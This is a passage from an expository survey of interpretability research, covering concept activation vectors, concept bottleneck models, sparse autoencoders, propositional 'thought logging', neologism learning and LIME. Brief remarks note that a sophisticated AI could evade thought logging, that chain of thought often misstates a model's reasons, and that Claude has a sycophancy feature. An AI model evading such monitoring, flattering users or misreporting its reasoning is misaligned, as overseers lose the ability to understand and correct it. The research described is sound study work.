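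They also showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. People answered correctly 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. This is decent evidence that TCAV can detect a difference that people miss in saliency maps, although a picture and its caption are much easier to tell apart than most pairs of concepts.

A model that graded diabetic eye disease was a harder case because nobody knew in advance which concepts it used. TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm for the mildest grade of disease, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. Consistent with this, the model often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. A doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the model to rely less on this sign for mild disease.

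Unlike an ordinary probe, TCAV tests whether a concept affects the output. But the derivative measures the effect of the vector, so it is evidence about stripes only if the vector represents stripes.

### Vectors that don't match their labels

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways a vector can differ from its label. It uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain several simple shapes with different colours and textures. Because the researchers define the Elements classes themselves, they know which concepts an accurate network has to use.

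The first problem is that vectors for the same concept disagree from layer to layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding one at an earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the other at a later layer:

*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂,

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the activations at the two layers and *f* is the part of the network between them. They proved that this can hold for every input only if *f* is a linear function plus one that repeats itself at intervals of *v*₁, which would be a strange coincidence in a trained network. In experiments, even vectors that they had optimised for consistency left some error. The ordinary vectors for "striped" were more consistent than random ones, so they did seem to share something.

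TCAV scores can disagree too. In one Elements network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. To see how common this was, Nicolson and colleagues calculated

consistency = |2(*q* − 0.5)|,

where *q* is the fraction of layers whose score is above the average for random vectors. It is 1 if all the layers agree on the direction of the effect, 0 if they are evenly split, and 0.5 if three-quarters agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. But 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ImageNet results were 0.5 or lower, so a researcher who tests a single layer has a fair chance of picking one that many of the others contradict.

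A second problem is that one vector can mix several concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which triangles were the only red shapes. The TCAV score for "red" was high for the class "striped triangles", although colour wasn't part of the class's definition. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use redness. This isn't quite conclusive, because a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. Changing the colours of the test shapes would be a more direct test. The score can be high because the network uses red or because its "red" vector also points towards triangles, and the score alone doesn't show which.

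Vectors can also depend on where a concept appears. When the examples of stripes were all on the left of the image, the resulting vector represented something closer to "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues used such vectors to show that a network had learned to use location. For a class that required striped triangles on the left, the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left scored highly, while those for the right often did no better than random vectors.

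Their last example, from medicine, is the most worrying. They trained a network to recognise melanoma and made vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. With random skin images as counterexamples, the classifiers used to make the vectors were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised the accuracy to 60–75%, but vectors for opposite concepts then often resembled each other. The vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, probably because the two shared the same counterexamples.

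Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful scores. Yet many of the scores had looked convincing, because they agreed across layers and the irregular features counted towards malignancy, as a doctor would expect. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that the network reasoned like a dermatologist.

### Repairs to concept vectors

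Nicolson and colleagues recommend some simple checks: making vectors for several layers, comparing the vectors for related concepts, and looking at which parts of the image contribute to them. More recent work tries to improve the vectors.

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, propose combining the layers. They compress the vectors from each layer to a common size, align them, and fuse them into one vector per concept, which they translate back into every layer. In the image classifier GoogLeNet, this reduced the standard deviation across layers of the score for "dotted" in zebra pictures from 0.218 to 0.019. The method also made the scores harder to manipulate. When the researchers altered the example pictures to make "dotted" look important for classifying zebras, its score at the targeted layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96 with ordinary vectors, but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with the fused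 one.

The fused scores were bound to become more stable, because the training procedure directly penalises differences between layers, but that doesn't make them correct. He, Sinha and colleagues describe "zigzagged" as irrelevant to zebras, and in GoogLeNet its fused vectors scored well below those for "striped" (0.50 against 0.70). But in ResNet50V2 both concepts averaged 0.597 with the fused vectors, and in MobileNetV2 "zigzagged" scored higher than "striped" (0.628 against 0.600). If different layers hold different aspects of stripes, as Nicolson and colleagues suspect, some of the disagreement between layers was information about the network, and the fused vector hides it.

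Mixed concepts have a similar remedy. In photographs of celebrities, beards and neckties often appear together, so their vectors point in similar directions, and steering an image generator towards "necktie" may add a moustache as well. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train all the vectors together and add a penalty for overlap:

*L* = *L*₁ + α‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖².

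*L*₁ measures how well the vectors fit their own concepts. The rows of *C* are the vectors, scaled to length 1, so *CC*ᵀ contains the similarity between each pair. The penalty is zero when the vectors are all at right angles to each other, and α sets its weight. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost exactly at right angles and could still distinguish images with a concept from images without it nearly as well as before.

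This is clearly useful for steering but more doubtful for explanation, because the network may represent beards and moustaches in overlapping directions. In that case, vectors at right angles could describe the concepts better than they describe the network. Kim and colleagues regarded such overlap as natural and even helpful, since training a classifier to separate brown hair from black hair gives a vector for the difference.

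Another repair changes how researchers calculate each vector. A linear classifier is trained to separate the examples as well as possible, so its vector can reflect things that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose one neuron holds the concept plus some noise, and a second neuron holds only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, which gives the vector (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first neuron, so its true direction is (1, 0). If the class score depends only on the second neuron and rises with it, the classifier's vector gives a negative derivative for a concept that has no influence on the score. Pattern-based vectors avoid this by modeling how the activations change with the concept, instead of how to predict the concept from the activations. Pahde and colleagues introduced these vectors, and Erogullari and colleagues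 use them as their starting point.

Even with these repairs, a researcher must choose which layer and which examples to use. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still treats the best layer as dependent on the concept and the network. It recommends taking all the examples from one class when looking for irrelevant cues that a network has picked up. For example, to make a vector for the rulers that appear in some photographs of melanomas, a researcher would compare melanomas with and without a ruler, so that the vector doesn't also reflect the difference between melanomas and harmless moles.

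### Letting an algorithm find the concepts

TCAV can only answer questions that someone thinks of asking. Ghorbani and colleagues were concerned that people would fail to choose the right concepts, and few people would have thought of jerseys. Their method, automated concept-based explanation (ACE), looks for candidates by itself:

1. Take pictures from one class, say police vans, and cut each into segments at three levels of detail, so that some segments contain a texture, some a part such as a wheel, and some a whole object.
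2. Resize every segment, run it through the network as if it were a complete picture, and record the activations.
3. Group segments with similar activations, and discard any that don't fit their group well. Each remaining group is a candidate concept.
4. Calculate a TCAV score for each group.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes and tested the three properties in their definition. To test coherency, they showed about 30 people sets of six images and asked which one didn't belong. People were right 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% with human-labelled groups. To test meaningfulness, they asked people to choose between segments from one group and random segments from the same class. People chose the segments from the group 95.6% of the time.

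They also asked people to describe the chosen group in one word. On average, only 56% gave the most popular word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People evidently saw that the segments belonged together but were less sure what the segments had in common. So under the natural-language definition, it is unclear which concept ACE has found.

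To test the concepts' importance, the researchers added and removed segments from 1,000 pictures. The five most important concepts were enough to recover about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify over 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The researchers also scattered pieces of a class's four top concepts at random over a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. For those 20 classes, the right textures and parts seem to be almost enough for the network to identify the class, however they are arranged.

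ACE can only find concepts that fit inside a segment, so it would miss "sunny" or "taken at an angle". It also groups segments by their activations after resizing, and the resized segments are quite unlike the pictures the network was trained on. Later methods drop the segments and apply standard techniques, such as clustering or matrix factorisation, directly to the activations. Sparse autoencoders are used in a related way in language models. Lee and colleagues note that people must still work out what the results of all such methods mean, and that some results may have no clear meaning.

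### Networks that predict concepts first

Concept bottleneck models are built to predict concepts, so researchers don't have to search for them in a finished network. Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes the design and the problems found with it since. One part of the network, *f*, predicts a list of concepts from the input, and a second part, *g*, predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In one of Koh and colleagues' examples, *f* predicts concepts such as the state of the joint space from a knee X-ray, and *g* uses them to grade the severity of the disease.

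Training needs examples that have labels for the concepts as well as the answers. If *c* is the correct list of concepts and *y* the correct answer, training both parts together minimises

*L*_answer(*g*(*f*(*x*)), *y*) + λ*L*_concept(*f*(*x*), *c*),

where the two terms measure the errors in the answer and in the concepts, and λ determines how much the concepts count.

Bottleneck models are attractive because people can correct their reasoning. If *f* fails to detect a narrowed joint space, a doctor can change that one value and see what grade *g* then gives. But a bottleneck model doesn't explain an existing network. Researchers can convert most image classifiers into bottleneck models, but they have to train the new network, which may reach its answers differently from the old one. TCAV and ACE leave the original network unchanged.

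With TCAV, the main doubts are whether the network uses a concept vector's direction and whether that direction means what its label suggests. A bottleneck model removes the first doubt because it computes its answer from the concept values, but those values may still not mean what their labels suggest.

The main threat to their meaning is leakage, in which the concept values carry information that isn't part of the concepts. Imagine a bottleneck version of the politeness task with a single concept, "contains please". The first part gives a value between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". Suppose training produces these values:

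| Message | Value for "contains please" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "please" | 0.9 | Polite |
| Contains only "thank you" | 0.2 | Polite |
| Contains neither phrase | 0.1 | Not polite |

Every concept prediction and every answer is correct. But *g* has learned to answer "polite" whenever the concept value is above 0.15, so the value also encodes "thank you", which its label doesn't show. Anyone who trusted the labels would be puzzled that a message without "please" was classified as polite. Worse, if they replaced the 0.2 with the accurate value, 0, they would change a correct answer into a wrong one.

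Sinha and Zhang credit Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with discovering leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that training the concepts and the answer together caused substantial leakage even when the concepts were statistically independent. This makes sense because the part of the training objective that scores the answer rewards passing any information through the concepts that helps predict it.

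Other experiments found related problems. When Raman and colleagues covered the part of a picture that showed a concept, bottleneck models still predicted the concept. This is sometimes reasonable, because a person who recognises a bird from its wings can guess the shape of its beak. But the model's explanation then includes a beak that isn't visible. Sinha and colleagues made small changes to pictures that removed concepts from the model's explanation, or added new ones, without changing its answer.

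Researchers have proposed several remedies for leakage, which follow from different views about the cause:

- If the list of concepts is too short, a model can have extra concepts without labels, which hold whatever else the task needs. The model then has less reason to hide information in the labelled ones, but people have to interpret the new ones.
- A side channel can carry information straight from the picture to the answer. This too relieves the pressure, but the answer no longer depends only on the concepts, which was the reason for building a bottleneck.
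- If the concepts are entangled, a model can first split the picture into independent factors and then match these to the concepts.
- Some models treat each concept as a probability distribution and not as a fixed value.

Sinha and Zhang compare ten designs, including the original one, on six properties such as protection against leakage, resistance to small changes in the input, and sensible responses to human corrections. Only four protect against leakage, and none has all six properties. They say the model with extra unlabelled concepts doesn't protect against leakage, even though its designers meant it partly as a remedy for that problem. Bottleneck models also still take a lot of work to build, because someone has to label the concepts in every training example. Some researchers now use large language models for this, which saves work but adds another system whose output people have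 to trust.

### A method or a vocabulary

The different kinds of concept-based research have no procedure in common.

| Approach | Who chooses the concepts | What the researchers need | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | The researcher | Activations and gradients from an existing network | Scores that are no more consistent than those of random vectors, or a vector that mixes concepts |
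| ACE | A grouping algorithm, after which people supply names | The same, and pictures of the class | People who see no common theme, or predictions that survive without the concept |
| Bottleneck models | The designer | Control over training, and labels for the concepts | Concept values that carry other information |

Some concept-based explanations rely only on a model's inputs and outputs, not its activations. Calling a study "concept-based" therefore means that its explanation uses units people recognise, regardless of what access the study needs or how it was done.

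This requirement is still more than a choice of words, because an explanation can fail it. Ghorbani and colleagues tested for it by asking people to find the odd image out. An account of a circuit doesn't have to meet this requirement, and can be correct even if nobody has a word for what the circuit's parts represent. By this report's test, the difference between concept-based and bottom-up mechanistic work is therefore substantive.

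Concept-based interpretability differs less from high-level interpretability, but the two are not the same. "Red" is a concept in most of this research, and networks often represent colours in their earliest layers, so concept-based work need not be high-level in any of the usual senses. A network's objective is a high-level property, but it isn't a concept under Poeta and colleagues' definition, because it isn't a feature of a picture or a sentence. Research on honesty or plans can reasonably be called both concept-based and high-level.

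Concept-based interpretability and representation engineering sometimes differ only in name. Wenkmann and Garreau list steering models towards honesty, including the work of Zou and colleagues, among the uses of concept activation vectors. They also describe a popular shortcut for computing these vectors, which subtracts the average activations for random examples from the average for concept examples. In the politeness example that illustrated Zou and colleagues' method, this shortcut gives (⅔, ⅔, 0), which points in the same direction as the reading vector, (1, 1, 0). Whether researchers call the result a concept vector or a reading vector, they need the same access to the network, and the same experiments could prove them wrong.

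## Conceptual interpretability, a synonym and a contrast with belief

The LessWrong comment that listed the four names gave "conceptual interpretability" as a variant of "concept-based interpretability". In that use, the two terms are interchangeable and cover concept vectors and other ways of explaining a model with human concepts. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, instead contrasts conceptual interpretability, the study of which concepts a system represents, with propositional interpretability, the study of what it believes or wants.

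In AI safety, the similar phrase "conceptual research" usually refers to theoretical work, such as deciding what it would take for a network to have an objective. Chalmers's paper is conceptual research, since it reports no experiments. A study that trains probes to detect stripes is conceptual interpretability but not conceptual research.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers separates behavioural interpretability, which analyses inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which analyses a system's internals. He then divides mechanistic work into algorithmic interpretability, which includes most research on circuits, and representational interpretability, which studies what internal states stand for. Representational interpretability has two branches, conceptual and propositional. Conceptual interpretability "aims to understand the concepts that an AI system is using",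 such as *cat* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. Propositional interpretability studies propositional attitudes, which are states such as belief, desire or intention directed at a proposition such as "it is hot outside".

So Chalmers counts most conceptual interpretability as mechanistic, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes concept-based work from the mechanistic field. They disagree mainly about the word "mechanistic", which Chalmers uses for any work on internal mechanisms.

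Identifying the concepts active in a model doesn't establish what the model believes. Suppose a language model controls a farm's sprinklers, and a researcher sees that its "rain" feature is active. The feature could be active because the model has concluded that it is raining and should turn the sprinklers off, because it has the goal of making it rain, or because a user asked it to continue a story set in a storm. It could also be active for both "it is raining" and "it isn't raining". Chalmers gives the example of a system in which *kill* and *humans* are active, which could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

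To get from concepts to attitudes, a researcher has to find out how the concepts combine into a proposition and what attitude the system takes to it. Colognese and Jose's maze probes revealed the cheese's location but not the network's attitude to it. An objective is a kind of desire, so the search for objectives is propositional rather than conceptual interpretability in Chalmers's terms.

### Sparse autoencoders

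Chalmers's main example of conceptual interpretability is research with sparse autoencoders. These try to separate the features that a model stores in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes the activations *x* from one layer of a model, converts them into a long list of feature values *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, none of them negative, and uses the list to rebuild the activations:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

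Each *d* is a direction of length 1 in activation space, which the autoencoder learns. In a simple version, training minimises

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ).

The reconstruction term, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², penalises differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The sparsity term penalises every active feature, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

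An autoencoder trained on a layer with two neurons might learn three directions: "rain" at (1, 0), "cold" at (0, 1) and "snow" at (0.6, 0.8). The activations (0.6, 0.8) could then be 0.6 of "rain" plus 0.8 of "cold", or 1 of "snow". Both options rebuild the activations perfectly, but the sparsity term is 1.4λ for "rain" and "cold" and only λ for "snow", so training favours "snow". If the text describes a cold, rainy day and the network is combining "rain" and "cold", the autoencoder's output is a concept that the network isn't using. The sparsity term is based on the assumption that few concepts are active at once, so the quality of the results depends on how well that assumption holds.

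In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used the method to split 512 neurons in a single-layer language model into more than 4,000 features. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the leading language models. As Chalmers describes the result, the largest autoencoder had 34 million features. One responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. The features didn't match human concepts perfectly, though. Other bridges could activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and only a little over half of London's boroughs seemed to have their own feature.

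Training produces features without names. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey the ways of adding them. A common procedure is:

1. Collect the passages of text that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common.
3. Give the description to another model, ask it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each word in a sample of text, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real values.

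Bills and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 for the ordinary neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. Many neurons respond to a mixture of things, so a short description was unlikely to fit them well, and researchers hoped that sparse autoencoder features would be easier to name. But a high score shows only that the description predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does. Feldhus and Kopf point out that the score may also partly reflect the predicting model's own skill. Steering is a more direct test, because a researcher can check whether amplifying the feature has the effect its name suggests.

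Even a feature with an accurate name may not be a concept. Chalmers discusses one that is active when Claude is being sycophantic. People can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept, so this feature may represent a trait of the model rather than a concept it is using. Other features may correspond to a whole proposition, such as "this code is unsafe", or to an attitude, such as uncertainty.

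Researchers classify sparse autoencoders in several ways. Feldhus and Kopf discuss them as part of mechanistic interpretability but call the descriptions of features "concept-based". Chalmers acknowledges that people class the work as mechanistic, but describes the Claude result as a potential display of conceptual interpretability. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) groups sparse autoencoders with linear probes as "representational interpretability" methods. None of these labels changes how a researcher would train the autoencoder or what would show that a feature had the wrong name, so by this report's test, the choice between them is rhetorical when they describe the same study.

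### Logging a system's attitudes

Chalmers wants researchers to go beyond lists of concepts, and he proposes "thought logging" as a long-term challenge. The challenge is to build a second system that takes the facts about an AI's computation, and perhaps its environment, and lists the AI's propositional attitudes as they change. His toy log for a chess-playing system has four entries: the system has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes the move.

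A complete log might never end, because anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that either Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese, and one could keep adding alternatives. Chalmers suggests logging only "occurrent" attitudes, which are active at the time and which a network would encode in its activations. This leaves out "dispositional" attitudes, which are usually inactive and which a network would encode in its weights.

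Some readers who discussed the paper online thought the problem was more fundamental. One network might store "p or q" directly, while another stores only "p" and infers "p or q" when asked. A log of dispositional beliefs would describe both the same way. Chalmers's optional extension, "mechanism logging", could record the difference, but it would require much of the circuit analysis that a high-level approach is meant to avoid.

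His reason for thinking that logging is possible comes from psychosemantics, the study of what gives a mental state its content. Many theories in this area rely on information, use or both. These are the first two of Harding's criteria, and researchers can test them with probes and interventions. Chalmers reviews four existing methods with this in mind:

- **Causal tracing** uses activation patching to locate a stored fact. Meng and colleagues did this for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and then edited the model so that it placed the tower in Rome. It even advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so it hadn't acquired anything as general as a human belief. The method also handles only one chosen fact at a time.
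- **Probes** can look for propositions as well as concepts. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and used probes to read the position of the discs from its activations. When they altered the activations to change a disc's colour, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. However, researchers have to choose the propositions in advance and know which are true.
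- **Sparse autoencoders** don't need a list of propositions, but they mostly find concepts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* describes a common hypothesis on which a representation is the sum of its concept vectors. If that were the whole story, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would both be *e*(dog) + *e*(bites) + *e*(man), and nothing would show who bit whom.
- **Chain of thought** already consists of sentences, and may include goals and probabilities. But what a model writes is often an inaccurate account of why it gave an answer, and it probably leaves out many important attitudes.

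Feng and colleagues (2024) have made some progress on combining concepts. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name the network had linked to which country. Together the probes recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method still works for only a few kinds of proposition, and it doesn't help much with attitudes. Most of these methods find something like belief at best, and safety researchers would probably be more interested in goals.

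### Whether there are attitudes to find

An obvious objection to thought logging is that AI systems have no beliefs or desires, perhaps because they have no minds. Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining "generalised" propositional attitudes that don't require a mind. He thinks a thermostat has them, because it represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) responds to the objection by considering several philosophical theories of belief and desire, and concludes that language agents could have both on almost all of them. On one of these theories, believing something is just being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true.

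Chalmers's reply is easier to defend, but it weakens the conclusions. If a thermostat has a goal, learning that a language model has one doesn't tell us whether the model will make plans to achieve it. A useful log would have to show which kinds of goal lead to planning.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises an older problem from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, that several incompatible sets of attitudes may explain the same agent equally well. Someone who takes an umbrella may believe it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe it will be sunny and want some shade. White-box access could help in this case, because a researcher could check whether the agent's "rain" or "sun" feature was active. But according to the abstract, several interpretations may still fit after we take internal organisation into account. If so, the log would depend on its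 builder's choices. Méloux and colleagues found the same sort of multiplicity for circuits, so algorithmic explanations may have the same problem.

Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a related objection in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that current probes can't distinguish between a language model believing something and merely acting on it. A wedding planner who hires a tent may not believe that it will rain, but she accepts it for planning purposes because being wrong would be expensive. In a language model, both states would influence outputs, could occur across many subjects, and would be fairly consistent with the system's other states. But belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. They conclude that researchers need to watch how models behave in many different situations.

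They are right that a probe trained on one set of true and false sentences can't settle this. But that doesn't make studying internals the wrong approach, since a researcher could vary the stakes and run the probe in each situation. That would combine behavioural and white-box evidence. Friedman and Duede accept both, although they want behaviour to play the larger part.

Chalmers also considers the objection that we could explain everything a system does in terms of its algorithm, without mentioning beliefs. He agrees that this may be possible in principle, and that such explanations will often predict better. But he argues that people might not be able to follow these explanations, and that the explanations might leave out patterns that are obvious when we describe the system as pursuing a goal. He thinks a sophisticated system could find ways to evade thought logging, so he doesn't claim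 that it would make AI safe.

### Concepts that people lack

Chalmers allows that a system may have attitudes to propositions that no human sentence expresses, and suggests that a log might need new notation for them. The same issue arises for concepts. Feldhus and Kopf define a concept as a human-understandable description of something a model has learned to represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses a wider definition, in which a concept is any coherent, reusable unit of information in the network, whether or not people can describe it.

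On the wider definition, "conceptual" and "concept-based" differ in meaning. A researcher who finds a concept that only the model has is doing conceptual interpretability in Chalmers's sense, but the result isn't yet a concept-based explanation, because that requires units people recognise.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such concepts exist and that we need new words for them. Their best evidence is that Schut and colleagues found chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. So people may be able to learn concepts they lack. Hewitt and colleagues also think new words would discourage wishful thinking. For example, researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, and that name makes it easy to assume that the model's concept of sentiment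 matches ours.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that we may always be able to describe a machine's concept in a long enough phrase, but point out that it would be awkward to talk about houses without the word "house". They also expect the concepts of systems that surpass us to diverge from ours, since we don't yet know how to do what those systems will do. This is their answer to the objection that models trained on more human data will come to share our concepts.

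Their method teaches a language model a new word without changing anything else about it:

1. Add the word to the model's vocabulary, with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word when it enters the network.
2. Put the word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust only the new embedding until the model favours the responses that show the concept.

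Training requires access to the model's weights, but afterwards anyone can use the word in an ordinary prompt. Prompts without it produce the same responses as before.

Hewitt and colleagues first taught Google's Gemma model two human concepts, each as a new word. One word made the model much better at writing answers of a requested length. The other made its answers more varied, which they tested by asking it to guess a number from 1 to 9. The unmodified model nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would include the right number only about 20% of the time, whereas ten random guesses would include it 69% of the time. The new word made the model much more likely to find the right number.

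They also tried to learn a concept from the model. They had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma's answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 by its own scoring when it was asked for "extremely" good responses in this new sense, and 3.2 when it was asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is modest and doesn't show that Gemma's concept of a good answer is one that people lack. Many of the low-scoring responses were refusals, which people often dislike too.

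Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked whether a model can explain what a new word means. They taught a small version of Gemma seven words, one at a time, and asked it for synonyms and longer descriptions. To check an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured

(score with the explanation − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score).

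A result of 100% means that the explanation changes the model's answers as much as the training examples would suggest.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
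| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked surprisingly well, given that the researchers had never trained Gemma to describe the words. Gemma answered a questionnaire about each word, and a more powerful model, Gemini, summarised the answers to produce the final description. But Gemini could have used the style of Gemma's answers rather than their content, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

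Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms". In an early, informal experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a Gemini model from 37 sentences to 4. Google develops both models, so they may have picked up the association from similar training data.

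The last experiment comes closest to a concept that people lack. The researchers trained one new word on responses that Gemini assigned a higher probability than a reference response, a property that people can't easily see. Gemma then produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead of the word. For short answers, a concept that people have, the examples worked better than the new word (92% against 74%). So new words may be most useful when people can't describe what they want.

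These experiments show that a new word can control a model, and that the model can often say something useful about it. They are weaker evidence that the method uncovers concepts the model already had, because training might create a new association. Most of the concepts were also human ones that the researchers had chosen. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt adds that researchers don't yet know when a model can describe what it has learned, and that it may be less able to do so for concepts that depend less on particular words. Those may well be the concepts people most need explained.

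## Model-agnostic interpretability, three kinds of independence from the model

Model-agnostic interpretability, in the established sense, needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, say that an explanation method should work on any model and should therefore treat the model as a black box. Hewitt and colleagues, by contrast, had to adjust numbers inside Gemma to teach it a new word.

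Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use "portability" for whether a method needs a model's internals. A method can be portable even if its inventor had one kind of model in mind. The partial dependence profile, for example, sets one feature to a chosen value, leaves the other features as they are in the data, and averages the model's predictions. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, notes that the profile began as a summary of one family of models but applies to any model trained on labelled examples, because it needs only inputs and outputs.

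In 2016 the main alternative was to use models simple enough to read, such as short decision trees. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argue that this restriction reduces accuracy, and that separating the explanation from the model has other advantages. The explanation can refer to words even if the model works with lists of numbers. Its length can suit the reader, and readers vary a lot (one user found 41 rules overwhelming, while another worked through 29,050). A company that replaces its model can keep the same kind of explanation, and anyone choosing between two models can compare them in the same terms. Ribeiro et al. concede that black-box explanations may be unacceptable where the law requires exact ones, and that they are harder to use for correcting a model.

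### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues' own method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the idea that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole but still behave simply near one input. To explain why a classifier labelled a particular review "positive", a researcher would:

1. Divide the review into parts that a person can recognise, in this case words. For a picture, the parts would be patches of similar pixels.
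2. Make many altered versions by removing random words.
3. Run the classifier on each version and record the probability of "positive".
4. Give each version a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few words, to these probabilities. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

The simple model is called a surrogate. If *f* is the original model, *x* the input and *g* a possible surrogate, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

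*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

Here *z* is an altered input, *z*′ is a list of 1s and 0s recording which parts it keeps, and π(*z*) is its weight from step 4. *L* therefore measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near *x*. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues simply forbid surrogates with more than a set number of words. The weight is

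π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²),

where *D* is the distance between the two inputs and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The choice of σ can change an explanation substantially. Suppose we explain the first politeness network's label for "please send the file, thank you" by removing one or both of the polite phrases. The output is 1 ("polite") for three of the four versions and 0 for the version with neither phrase. If all four versions are weighted equally, the best surrogate gives each phrase a coefficient of 0.5. If the original has a weight of 1, the versions with one phrase 0.5 each, and the version with neither 0.1, each coefficient falls to 0.2. Removing a single phrase from the original doesn't change the output, so a more local explanation gives each phrase a smaller coefficient.

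Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME on models they could read. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words per review, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. They also tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. One classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on its test set, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. The classifier's accuracy on religious and atheist websites was only 57.3%.

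In another experiment, they deliberately trained a classifier to use snow to tell wolves from huskies, by training it only on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without it. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A second look at the photographs may have helped a little, but the change is large. So a method can expose a serious fault in a model without access to the model's internals.

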